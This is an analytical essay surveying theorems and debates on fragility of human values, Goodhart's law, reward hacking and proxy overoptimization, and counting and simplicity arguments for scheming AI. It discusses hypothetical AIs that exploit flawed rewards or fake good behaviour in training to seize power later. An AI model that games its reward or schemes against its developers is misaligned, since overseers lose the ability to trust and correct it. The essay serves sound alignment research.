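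One reply to the comparison was that a convincing face is a typical example of what the system has learned, while an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. The image that a network rates as the most face-like of all possible images may not look like a face. This difference is a real gap in the analogy, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring future would be bad.

Grace also argued that if AI gradually becomes part of the world's systems and people can keep changing it, the outcome depends on how strongly its errors push the future off course relative to people's ability to correct them. This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe from fragility, but it doesn't affect the claim that a near-miss goal would be disastrous if an AI optimized it without interference.

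The most popular comment on Grace's essay objected that "a little bit wrong" has no meaning until someone specifies how to measure distance between goals. Two goals that seem similar to people may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and vice versa. A later reviewer added that fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so it depends on which changes we consider and on how the AI turns its goal into outcomes. For example, an AI that asks permission before doing anything irreversible could have a flawed goal without causing a disaster.

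With the right distance, we can even prove that value isn't fragile. Suppose f(s) is the value people assign to a state s, g(s) is the value the AI assigns to it, and the two never differ by more than ε in any state. If the AI chooses y, and the best state for people is x, then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI prefers y to x or is indifferent. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the AI's values are never wrong by more than 0.01, people lose at most 0.02 when it chooses y over x, however powerful it is. By this measure of distance, no goal very close to people's values is disastrous. Deleting boredom isn't a near miss, because it greatly changes the value of a future that repeats one experience forever. But it is hard to ensure that an AI's values are this close, because developers can test only some states and the values could be badly wrong in one they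 didn't test.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a goal omits something people care about. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a lowest possible level. More of any attribute is better for people but uses up limited resources. The AI's goal increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

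Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the AI could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something it cares about. The result holds for every goal that omits an attribute, which is stronger than a claim about most such goals.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which omitting any attribute from the AI's goal can push human utility below any given level. The first is that, for every u, the states that available resources allow and that people value at u or more form a compact set when the attributes' lower limits are ignored. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and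 the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of the four. Whichever two attributes the AI's goal includes, optimizing it eventually makes the designers' utility lower than it was at the start.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that the condition that an omitted attribute can fall low enough may not hold. Suppose people value happiness x plus beauty y, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that maximizes only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This leaves people slightly better off if they started with 2 units of each, but worse off if they started with 3. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

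He suggests a simpler condition. If some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today, then optimizing the incomplete goal eventually makes the world worse than it is now. The product of ten values meets this condition, since any future without one of the ten has a value of zero.

Neth notes that a goal can also include every feature but give some the wrong weight, a case the model doesn't cover. The theorems therefore support the conclusion about deletions in the product example but don't apply to shifted exponents.

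### Passing a test and still being catastrophic

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider range of errors. In its model, researchers train an AI until its value function passes a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimize the world. As the AI's optimizing power grows without limit, the world becomes almost certain to end up in a state that the AI rates close to the maximum. Cross and colleagues call a value function catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level in this limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization.

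The simplest model has finitely many states, each with a value between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of states to which the AI and people assign different values. If people give no state a value of 1, a catastrophic value function can pass any test that allows disagreement about even one state, because it only has to give the worst state a value of 1. If people give some states a value of 1 and use at least three different values, a catastrophic value function must differ from theirs on all of those states and at least one more.

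In one example, an AI controls two railroad switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 would cause it. A catastrophic goal can therefore differ from human values in a single state, but the share of such goals may be small. Suppose we pick one of the four settings at random and replace its value with a random number between 0 and 1. The AI causes a crash only if we pick the crash setting and its new value is above 0.9. The probability of this is 1/4 × 1/10, or 2.5%.

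Cross and colleagues' theorem about continuous worlds is the clearest case of a disastrous goal existing at every distance from human values. A state of the world is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, which could be the positions of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The test samples states from a distribution with a probability density, and an AI passes if the probability that its value for a state differs from the human value by more than α is less than β. By the theorem, for every human value function and all α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic value function passes the test.

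The proof constructs the AI's value function by taking the human one and adding a thin spike at a state that people consider the worst possible, so that the AI's function is highest there. Because the function is continuous, the spike must have some width, but making it thin enough keeps the probability of sampling a state within it below β. A few other adjustments ensure that no other state has as high a value. An AI with enough optimizing power will then almost certainly bring about a state close to the worst one.

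The sampling assumption matters because if there is a single worst state and the researchers always test it, no fully catastrophic value function can pass, though some that are arbitrarily close to fully catastrophic still can.

Cross and colleagues also consider an AI that cares about every attribute people care about but trades them off differently. They assume that human value and the AI's value both rise continuously with each attribute, and that the set of possible combinations is bounded. Some such AI will then reduce human value to a given level η or below if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, is worth η or less to people. For example, a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

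The same thing can happen with the ten values. An AI might maximize a weighted sum of the ten shares instead of their product. Both increase with every share, which is all this test requires of a near miss, though some people may not consider the sum one. The AI will spend the whole budget on the value with the highest weight, so V will be zero. If we draw the weights from a continuous distribution, a tie for first place has probability zero, so almost all of these goals are disastrous.

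These theorems prove that disastrous near misses exist, but they don't show that such near misses are common. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe the goals in their continuous construction as unnatural, and they expect that if the test is strong, the most natural goals that pass it will be well aligned. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a distribution over the goals that training produces. Cross and colleagues consider weighting goals by simplicity, but note that this could give almost any answer, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

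### Which errors does training make?

*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research proposal, claims that a substantial share of near misses are disastrous. In its extreme example, a one-bit change puts a minus sign in front of the human value function, which then ranks the worst outcome as the best. The proposal also observes that small changes usually have small effects. It concludes that a "non-trivial fraction" of the approximations to human values that would end up in an AI would lead to catastrophe, and another non-trivial fraction to good outcomes. This is the right kind of claim for a prediction, but the proposal presents it as a belief and doesn't estimate either fraction.

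Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* is more explicit about its measure. The relevant quantity is the share of futures that would achieve most of the value of the best feasible ones, with each future weighted by its probability if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. In a toy model, value is the product of five factors, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, and fewer than 2% of futures reach half of that.

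With ten factors, the average would be about 0.001, compared with the 0.95 that an AI with slightly wrong exponents achieves. Both models multiply their factors, but the results differ because Forethought draws each factor at random, while the AI deliberately increases all ten.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against inferring that a great future is improbable just because few possible futures are great. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but there are many airplanes because engineers tried to build them. A comment under *Value is Fragile* summed up the pessimistic case as "big space, small target, poor aim". Fragility concerns the size of the target, so judging the aim requires evidence about training.

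Training could delete values as well as shift their weights. If each of the ten values independently had a 5% chance of being missing from an AI's goal, at least one would be missing with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The argument that an exponent of exactly 0 has probability zero would then fail, because it relies on the exponents having a continuous distribution.

Training can also leave the balance between two values undetermined, much as the rewards in the coin game didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. Suppose two of the ten values always rise and fall together in training, so training fixes only the sum of their exponents, at 2. If the first exponent is w, the second is 2 − w, and the future keeps w(2 − w) of its value. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the future keeps two thirds of its value on average, with about a 5%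 chance of losing more than nine tenths. But if training tends to produce a goal that includes only one of the two values, as it did in the game, nearly every run ends with a goal that makes the future worthless.

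## Proxy goals under strong optimization

Developers who can't measure what they want have to reward a proxy, and training can produce an AI that pursues the proxy. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams, whose results reflect what students know until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

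Goodhart's law doesn't specify how many proxies fail, how much optimization it takes, or what counts as failure. Failure could mean ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order or ranking a disastrous policy highest. To predict a catastrophe, we need the stronger claim that, for a substantial share of the proxies developers are likely to use, the policy an AI actually reaches is disastrous. Most theorems about proxies establish something weaker on at least one of these points.

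### Almost all proxies are hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward function hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it ranks no two combinations in the wrong order, so it is unhackable.

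This changes if the robot can randomize. Suppose it cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. This policy has a proxy value of 1.2, compared with 1 for always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Its true value is also 1.2, but the true value of always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen is 2.

Skalse and colleagues consider a finite environment and allow all stochastic policies, which can choose their actions at random. They prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

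Unhackable proxies are extremely rare. Because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, two reward functions rank policies identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other, once we ignore differences that never affect the ranking. For a given true reward that isn't constant, the unhackable proxies therefore form a single ray in a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. If there are at least two dimensions, a ray has no volume and is nowhere dense, so almost all proxies are hackable and hackability is also generic. The claim that most proxies are hackable fails only on the cardinality reading, because a ray has as many points as the whole space.

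### Hackable is not the same as harmful

A hackable proxy can be harmless. Suppose an AI can take one of three actions, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy values of 1, 0.49 and 0. The proxy is hackable because it ranks some lotteries in the wrong order. For example, it ranks a 49.5% chance of the best action, and otherwise the worst, above the middle action for certain. An AI that maximizes the proxy still takes the best action, and switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy value never lowers the expected true value by as much as 0.01.

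If we draw the proxy's three values independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the share of proxies that fail depends on what we count as failure.

| The proxy's mistake | Share of proxies |
|---|---|
| It ranks some pair of lotteries in the wrong order | All but a set with no volume |
| It ranks some pair of actions in the wrong order | 5/6 |
| Its favorite action isn't the best one | 2/3 |
| Its favorite action is the worst one | 1/3 |

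In the second row, the unhackable proxies fill an open region, so hackability is no longer generic and no longer holds for almost all proxies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem is that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this theorem, which fails if the vectors recording each policy's visits to states and actions all lie on one line. It also proves a counterpart of the main result for an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of its environment. If the set of policies is large enough, the wrong model again puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the correct model does or one of the two models makes every policy equally good.

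*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a narrower definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable only if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy and its optimal policy earns less true reward than that reference policy. If the reference policy picks one of the three actions at random, its expected true value is 0.5. A proxy correlates with the true values only if it scores the best action above the worst, so the action it scores highest is never the worst one, and no proxy is hackable. If the middle action were worth 0.49 instead of 0.5, about a third of the correlated proxies would be hackable, but maximizing them would lower the true value by less than 0.01 compared with acting at random.

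Small errors in a proxy can cause severe failures. In a constructed example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a very valuable state only occasionally, and only through an intermediate state. If a proxy gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the final reward, the optimal policy is to stay in that state forever. The example shows that such proxies exist, but not how common they are.

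Karwowski and colleagues estimated how common failures are. They generated small environments, such as grids and trees, and drew two reward functions at random. One served as the true reward, and mixtures of the two served as proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization increased. Such drops were much less common than hackability in Skalse and colleagues' sense, which applies to nearly all proxies. The 19.3% figure depends on how the environments and rewards were sampled, and it includes drops of any size. They also derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the drop.

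### How far to optimize an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems about proxy goals that omit an attribute apply to every such proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, but they guarantee damage only at the end of optimization. Their example of a website that recommends content can illustrate what happens earlier. The squares of the website's four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. The AI increases revenue and engagement equally, which reduces the other two.

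Utility rises to 20 when all four attributes are at 5, falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7, and ends at about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. Whether the proxy is beneficial or harmful therefore depends on where the AI stops.

Another of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describes the early part of this curve. If the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and the AI doesn't waste resources, a small enough amount of optimization is guaranteed to help. Developers can repeat these gains by replacing the proxy whenever the most valuable attributes change, as long as the AI moves slowly and doesn't stop them from changing its objective.

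*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) derives from five axioms that any optimized agent will put too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. It also proves that the share of quality covered falls toward zero as agents get more tools, because the number of aspects grows faster than evaluation can expand to cover them. The first result applies to every training method, but an agent can put too little effort into something without doing harm. When revenue and engagement are at 6, the website has too little diversity and well-being, but its utility is 19.5, well above where it started.

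### Value plus error

Another way to study proxies is to treat the score U as the sum of true value V and an error X. Developers, or a training algorithm, keep the candidates with the highest scores, which could be answers, plans or whole policies.

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. They are then interchangeable, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

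E[V | U = u] = u/2

The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3. For the best-scoring of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. With a perfect measure, the expected true values would be 3.2 and 4.9. Measurement error therefore removes about 29% of the possible gain, but selecting from more candidates always increases the expected true value.

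This depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, suppose the error still has mean 0 and variance 1 and is symmetric, but its size exceeds x with probability 0.19/x³ for any x above 0.58. The table compares the average true value of the candidates that reach a minimum score.

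| Minimum score | Average true value with normal error | With heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A normally distributed value almost never reaches 100, so nearly every candidate that scores 100 has a huge error. The error is independent of the value, so these candidates are about average in true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds in the limit of high scores whenever value and error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. They also prove that the average true value instead grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit.

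How much value strong optimization produces depends on how heavy the tail of the value is relative to that of the error. If value and error are independent and have the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, they are interchangeable, so value makes up half the score on average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that optimization stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

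In the bad case, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", the expected true value approaches the average over all candidates as selection gets stronger. Strong selection is then no better than picking a candidate at random, which is catastrophic only if the average candidate is catastrophic. Showing that optimizing a proxy is worse than not optimizing at all requires a further assumption, such as a dependence between error and value.

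### When error depends on value

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If value and error are jointly normal with mean 0, variances a and b and covariance c, the expected true value at a score of u is

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × u

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the coefficient is one half, as before. If value varies more than error, the coefficient is always positive. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −1/4, and selection lowers value from the start. The coefficient doesn't change with u, so a proxy of this kind that helps at first keeps helping. The rise and later fall in value described by Goodhart's law requires a different distribution.

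In the other example, true value is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur mostly among candidates with little value. In one version, a candidate with value v has an error above x with probability exp(−v(x² − 1)), for x of at least 1. Among candidates that score at least 100, the average true value is about 0.0001. As the score threshold rises, this average falls toward zero, so strong selection does worse than choosing at random.

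Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of value can make a proxy fail. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact except for candidates with values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Most very high scores then come from these middling candidates. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value of the selected candidates approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it actually approaches 1, because candidates with values near 1 need a smaller error to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, because the average true value levels off as selection gets stricter.

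### Staying close to the original model

When developers train a language model against a learned reward, they often penalize its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much its output probabilities have changed. They do this hoping that the reward is accurate for outputs like those of the original model.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if scores are heavy-tailed. With the heavy-tailed error above, a model could move one output in 100,000 to scores above a million. This would raise the average score by at least 10 while barely changing the average true value, and the KL divergence would be only about 0.0003. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and they think a standard penalty may well lead to a different one. They also prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true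 value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

They also examined two open reward models. Most of the scores they sampled looked light-tailed, though the results for one model on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. A model that takes texts of limited length has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can still follow a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide range.

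### Over-optimization in experiments

In earlier experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold-standard" reward model took the place of human judges, and the researchers trained smaller proxies on its labels. Optimizing a proxy first raised the gold score, which represented true reward, and eventually lowered it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the score fell because the proxies' errors depended on true reward, since light-tailed errors that were independent of it wouldn't produce a decline.

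*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the setup. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. If the formula held that far, the whole gain would be gone once the KL divergence was about 7.4 times its value at the peak. These experiments support a claim about particular families of learned proxies at measured levels of optimization, which is closer to what a forecast needs than a theorem about all proxies. The decline they measured was a loss of quality in a language model's answers, though, and not a catastrophe.

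A more recent result concerns how much a proxy can achieve before it fails. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can raise the expected reward by more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons in the training data, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If every response is relevant and K is large, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 37%.

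They tested the predicted dependence on data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any level of optimization. This peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M, up to a constant, although log M fit about as well for the smallest proxies. The theorem covers every proxy and policy in the model. It puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't prove that further optimization causes a loss.

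### How much a safe proxy has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to the claim that a catastrophe argument needs. They draw the true reward of each outcome independently from the same distribution and let a fully capable agent maximize a proxy. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first is the performance of a policy that uses no knowledge of the world, such as one that makes a robot fall over and lie there. The second is the performance of a capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary goal, which they assume is much worse.

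The theorem shows that a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward to keep average performance above the threshold. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and D grows as good results from arbitrary goals become rarer. If the threshold is 0.5, and the average performance under an arbitrary goal plus half a standard deviation is 0.01, then D is about 2.3. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

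A comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so supplying 2.3 billion bits would take billions of comparisons. But that many bits fit in less than 300 megabytes, and a reward model built on a network that has already learned from human text may contain a lot of information about what people value. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement, since specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some are unattainable. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem takes as given.

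The theorem covers every proxy with too little information, and its conclusion concerns the average over randomly drawn true rewards, so it supports a measure reading of "most goals" at full optimization. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, optimizing some proxy to some limited degree does better than the uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.

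The most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. As with the independent colors in the raven example, we then can't learn about one case from another. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version in which all outcomes within a group have the same reward, but different groups remain independent. Even then, if blackouts and floods are in different groups, learning that people dislike a blackout wouldn't help us predict whether they dislike a flood. A proxy trained on human judgments could need much less information if human values follow patterns that extend across groups.

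## Counting arguments for scheming

Counting arguments for scheming start from the fact that a schemer's goal doesn't have to resemble what developers want. A proxy goal can earn high reward in training because of such a resemblance, whereas a schemer behaves well only to gain power later.

Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance that a model is scheming if it is somewhat above human level, coherently pursues goals, understands its situation, and has gone through today's basic training methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. He thinks some version of the counting argument underlies most other arguments for expecting schemers.

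### The strict argument

Carlsmith compares models that would all earn high reward. In his gold coin example, a non-schemer wants coins, a close correlate of coins, or reward within an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. A schemer wants something beyond the episode. What he calls the strict counting argument has four steps:

1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
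2. Schemers can have a very wide range of goals and still earn high reward.
3. In this sense, there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

The first step is plausible as a description of what non-schemers mainly want. But a model that wants coins could also have any number of weak preferences that never affect its behavior in training, so there is more than one such goal.

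The second step holds only if scheming helps the AI achieve its goals. Carlsmith points out that training might keep changing a model's goals even while it cooperates, so any power it gained later would serve different goals. The power also has to come soon enough, since an AI that wants paperclips made this year gains nothing from taking over in ten years. Scheming could help in other ways, for example if AIs with different values cooperate, or if an AI values its own survival however much its values change. But he notes that several of these possibilities require more specific goals, which weakens the contrast with non-schemers.

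In a footnote to the third step, he explains that "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure, but he doesn't say which one.

The last step is the one Carlsmith has most trouble with. The natural way to justify it is to assume that training is equally likely to select any individual high-scoring model. Otherwise the odds of getting a schemer depend on two ratios:

odds of a schemer = (number of schemers / number of non-schemers) × (average probability per schemer / average probability per non-schemer)

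A count of goals doesn't show how strongly training favors some over others. In Carlsmith's example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset this, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps would have to favor non-schemers, and pressure toward higher reward can't separate two models that already earn the same. The example therefore shows that training could overcome an enormous majority, but not that it will. Carlsmith's main reason for hope is that schemers may earn slightly less reward, because they spend effort on working out when to play along and when to defect.

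The conclusion therefore requires a claim about the training-induced measure. Expecting a schemer requires that schemers have more than half of the weight among the high-scoring networks that training would produce, while worrying about one requires only that they have a substantial share.

### Four things to count

Whether schemer goals outnumber non-schemer goals depends on how we list them. If we list things an AI could want over all time, schemer goals easily outnumber the others, since paperclips, staples and happiness are already three goals against the single goal of gold coins on the episode. If goals are instead utility functions with real numbers as values, the weak preferences mentioned above make the non-schemer goals as numerous as the points in a cube, and the schemer goals can't outnumber them.

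We could instead count input-output functions, which specify what a network does in every situation. Suppose there are ten situations that never came up in training, with four possible actions in each. Then 4¹⁰, or about a million, functions behave perfectly in training and differ only in these situations. If a schemer could have any of 1,000 goals, and each goal determines all ten actions, at most 1,000 functions belong to schemers. That may be a thousand times as many as belong to models with the intended goal. But more than 99.9% of the functions belong to neither kind of model and specify haphazard behavior, so a random draw would almost never produce a schemer. Carlsmith considers only models that coherently pursue goals, which excludes the haphazard functions, but then we are counting goals again.

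A third option is to count programs, which gives more weight to behavior that a short program can produce. Suppose a program has 100 bits, and a planner takes up 60 of them. A non-schemer needs 20 more bits to specify the intended goal, which leaves 20 free to vary, so there are 2²⁰ non-schemers. Suppose a schemer needs s bits for the reasoning that leads it to play along, and almost any setting of the remaining 40 − s bits will do as its goal. There are then about 2⁴⁰⁻ˢ schemers. They outnumber non-schemers by about 1,024 to 1 if s is 10, but are outnumbered by the same factor if s is 30.

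Finally, we can weight each function by the volume of parameter settings that compute it. Many settings compute the same function, so a single non-schemer function could fill more of the parameter space than a million schemer functions. This measure is the closest to what the conclusion requires, especially if we define volume by the probability distribution from which developers draw the starting parameters. But training moves step by step from a starting point, so it may still reach some large regions less often than smaller ones.

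| What we count | Is it plausible that schemers have the majority? | Has anyone established it? | Would it make a schemer likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Yes, for a list of things to want | No, it depends on the list | Only if the goals are about equally likely |
| Input-output functions | Yes, compared with models that have the intended goal | No | No, because most functions pursue no goal |
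| Programs, weighted by length | Yes, if scheming takes fewer bits than the intended goal | No | Only if training favors short programs to the same degree |
| Parameter settings, weighted by volume | Unclear | No | Yes, if training reaches regions in proportion to their volume |

### Hubinger's reply

Much of this debate goes back to *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that scheming is the default outcome. He names three kinds of well-behaved model after religious figures. A "Christ" has the intended goal built in, a "Martin Luther" follows a description of the goal, as Luther followed the Bible, and a "Blaise Pascal" behaves well because it expects to benefit. According to Hubinger, there is essentially only one Christ, but there is more than one Luther because there are different ways to point to the Bible, and there are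 still more Pascals.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope read counting arguments for scheming as counts of functions, and their comparison with overfitting targets that reading. Hubinger replied that he had never believed in counting functions, which he considers unsound and often not well defined, and that he had meant counting programs or parameter settings. A critic objected that the phrase "only one", which Hubinger had used in a talk, makes no sense for parameter settings, because many of them compute the same function. Hubinger answered that the talk had explained the argument at a very high level.

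The critics' more important reply was that measuring parameter space instead of counting functions removes the reason for believing the premise. We can easily see why schemers might outnumber non-schemers among functions, but the claim that they also fill more of the parameter space is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do this count effectively. When a critic suggested using existing mathematical models of wide neural networks, Hubinger welcomed the idea but said it would be tricky to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. He can fairly deny having made the mistake, but his preferred version of the premise remains unsupported.

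One commenter offered some support for it. A network that performs well on long tasks has to make many long-range predictions, but it needs only one computation that tracks reward almost perfectly. If training turned one of the network's internal predictions into its goal more or less at random, the goal would probably be a long-run outcome. This is a better argument than listing possible goals such as paperclips and staples, because it concerns what networks actually compute. But the commenter acknowledged that it assumes the network has a separate place for a goal, and that directly pursuing reward might still have as much weight as all the long-run outcomes together.

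### Are goals the right things to count?

According to Carlsmith, some analyses of scheming treat a model as having a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope call the underlying view goal realism, which holds that a model's goal is a basic fact about it that explains its behavior. They favor goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that attributing a goal to it is a way of summarizing the resulting behavior.

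Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that asks a language model for several operation plans and picks the one that a classifier considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that if the system considers more plans, it will find ones that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than start blackmailing administrators into canceling surgeries. The example shows that a component that scores plans needn't determine what the whole system pursues. But this system simply searches through suggestions, and a model that plans its own long projects could work quite differently.

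Their other example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise inner goal. Evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. A reader pointed out that South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman, which suggests that behavior shaped by selection can stop serving its original function when circumstances change.

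Carlsmith objected that explicit goals do explain some human behavior. People buy tickets to New York because they want to go there, and an equally strategic AI could have goals in the same sense. In the discussion, the critics' side replied that the essay was not meant to deny that some AIs will have goals. It was meant to show that a goal-counting argument fails without the principle of indifference, and that goal realism is the most plausible way to rescue the principle here.

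The dispute between goal realism and reductionism affects how we count goals more than whether scheming is possible. Even if a goal is only a pattern of behavior, training might produce the pattern of behaving well until a chance to take over arises. But reductionism gives us no reason to treat paperclips, staples and happiness as separate candidates with similar chances. Their chances would depend on which patterns training encourages and how those patterns extend to new situations. Goal realism doesn't make the candidates equally likely either, because training could still produce some goals far more often than others.

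### Simplicity as a weighted count

Simplicity arguments assume that training favors simple models, instead of treating all models as equally likely. In a toy model of Hubinger's that Carlsmith discusses, an AI's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world knowledge, its planning procedure and its goal. Schemers and non-schemers differ only in their goals. Since almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, training can produce a schemer with a very simple goal.

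"Simple" can mean that the network's algorithm would fit in a few lines of code, or that the network uses few parameters to encode it. Carlsmith warns against a third use, in which people call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. In that sense, "schemers are simpler" only restates the counting argument.

He estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each then takes up at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the network. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to understand what its developers want in order to fake it, so it saves only on the parameters that turn a concept into a goal. If the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label any one of them,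 so the saving might be about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

Whether that is negligible depends on why simplicity matters. If simpler models do better only because they can use the spare parameters to earn more reward, 50 parameters make almost no difference. If training instead selects a program of n bits with probability proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, saving 50 bits multiplies a model's odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, and nobody has shown that it does. Even if it did, the reasoning involved in scheming would also take up space, and 60 bits of it would reverse the advantage. The outcome would then depend on small differences that nobody has measured.

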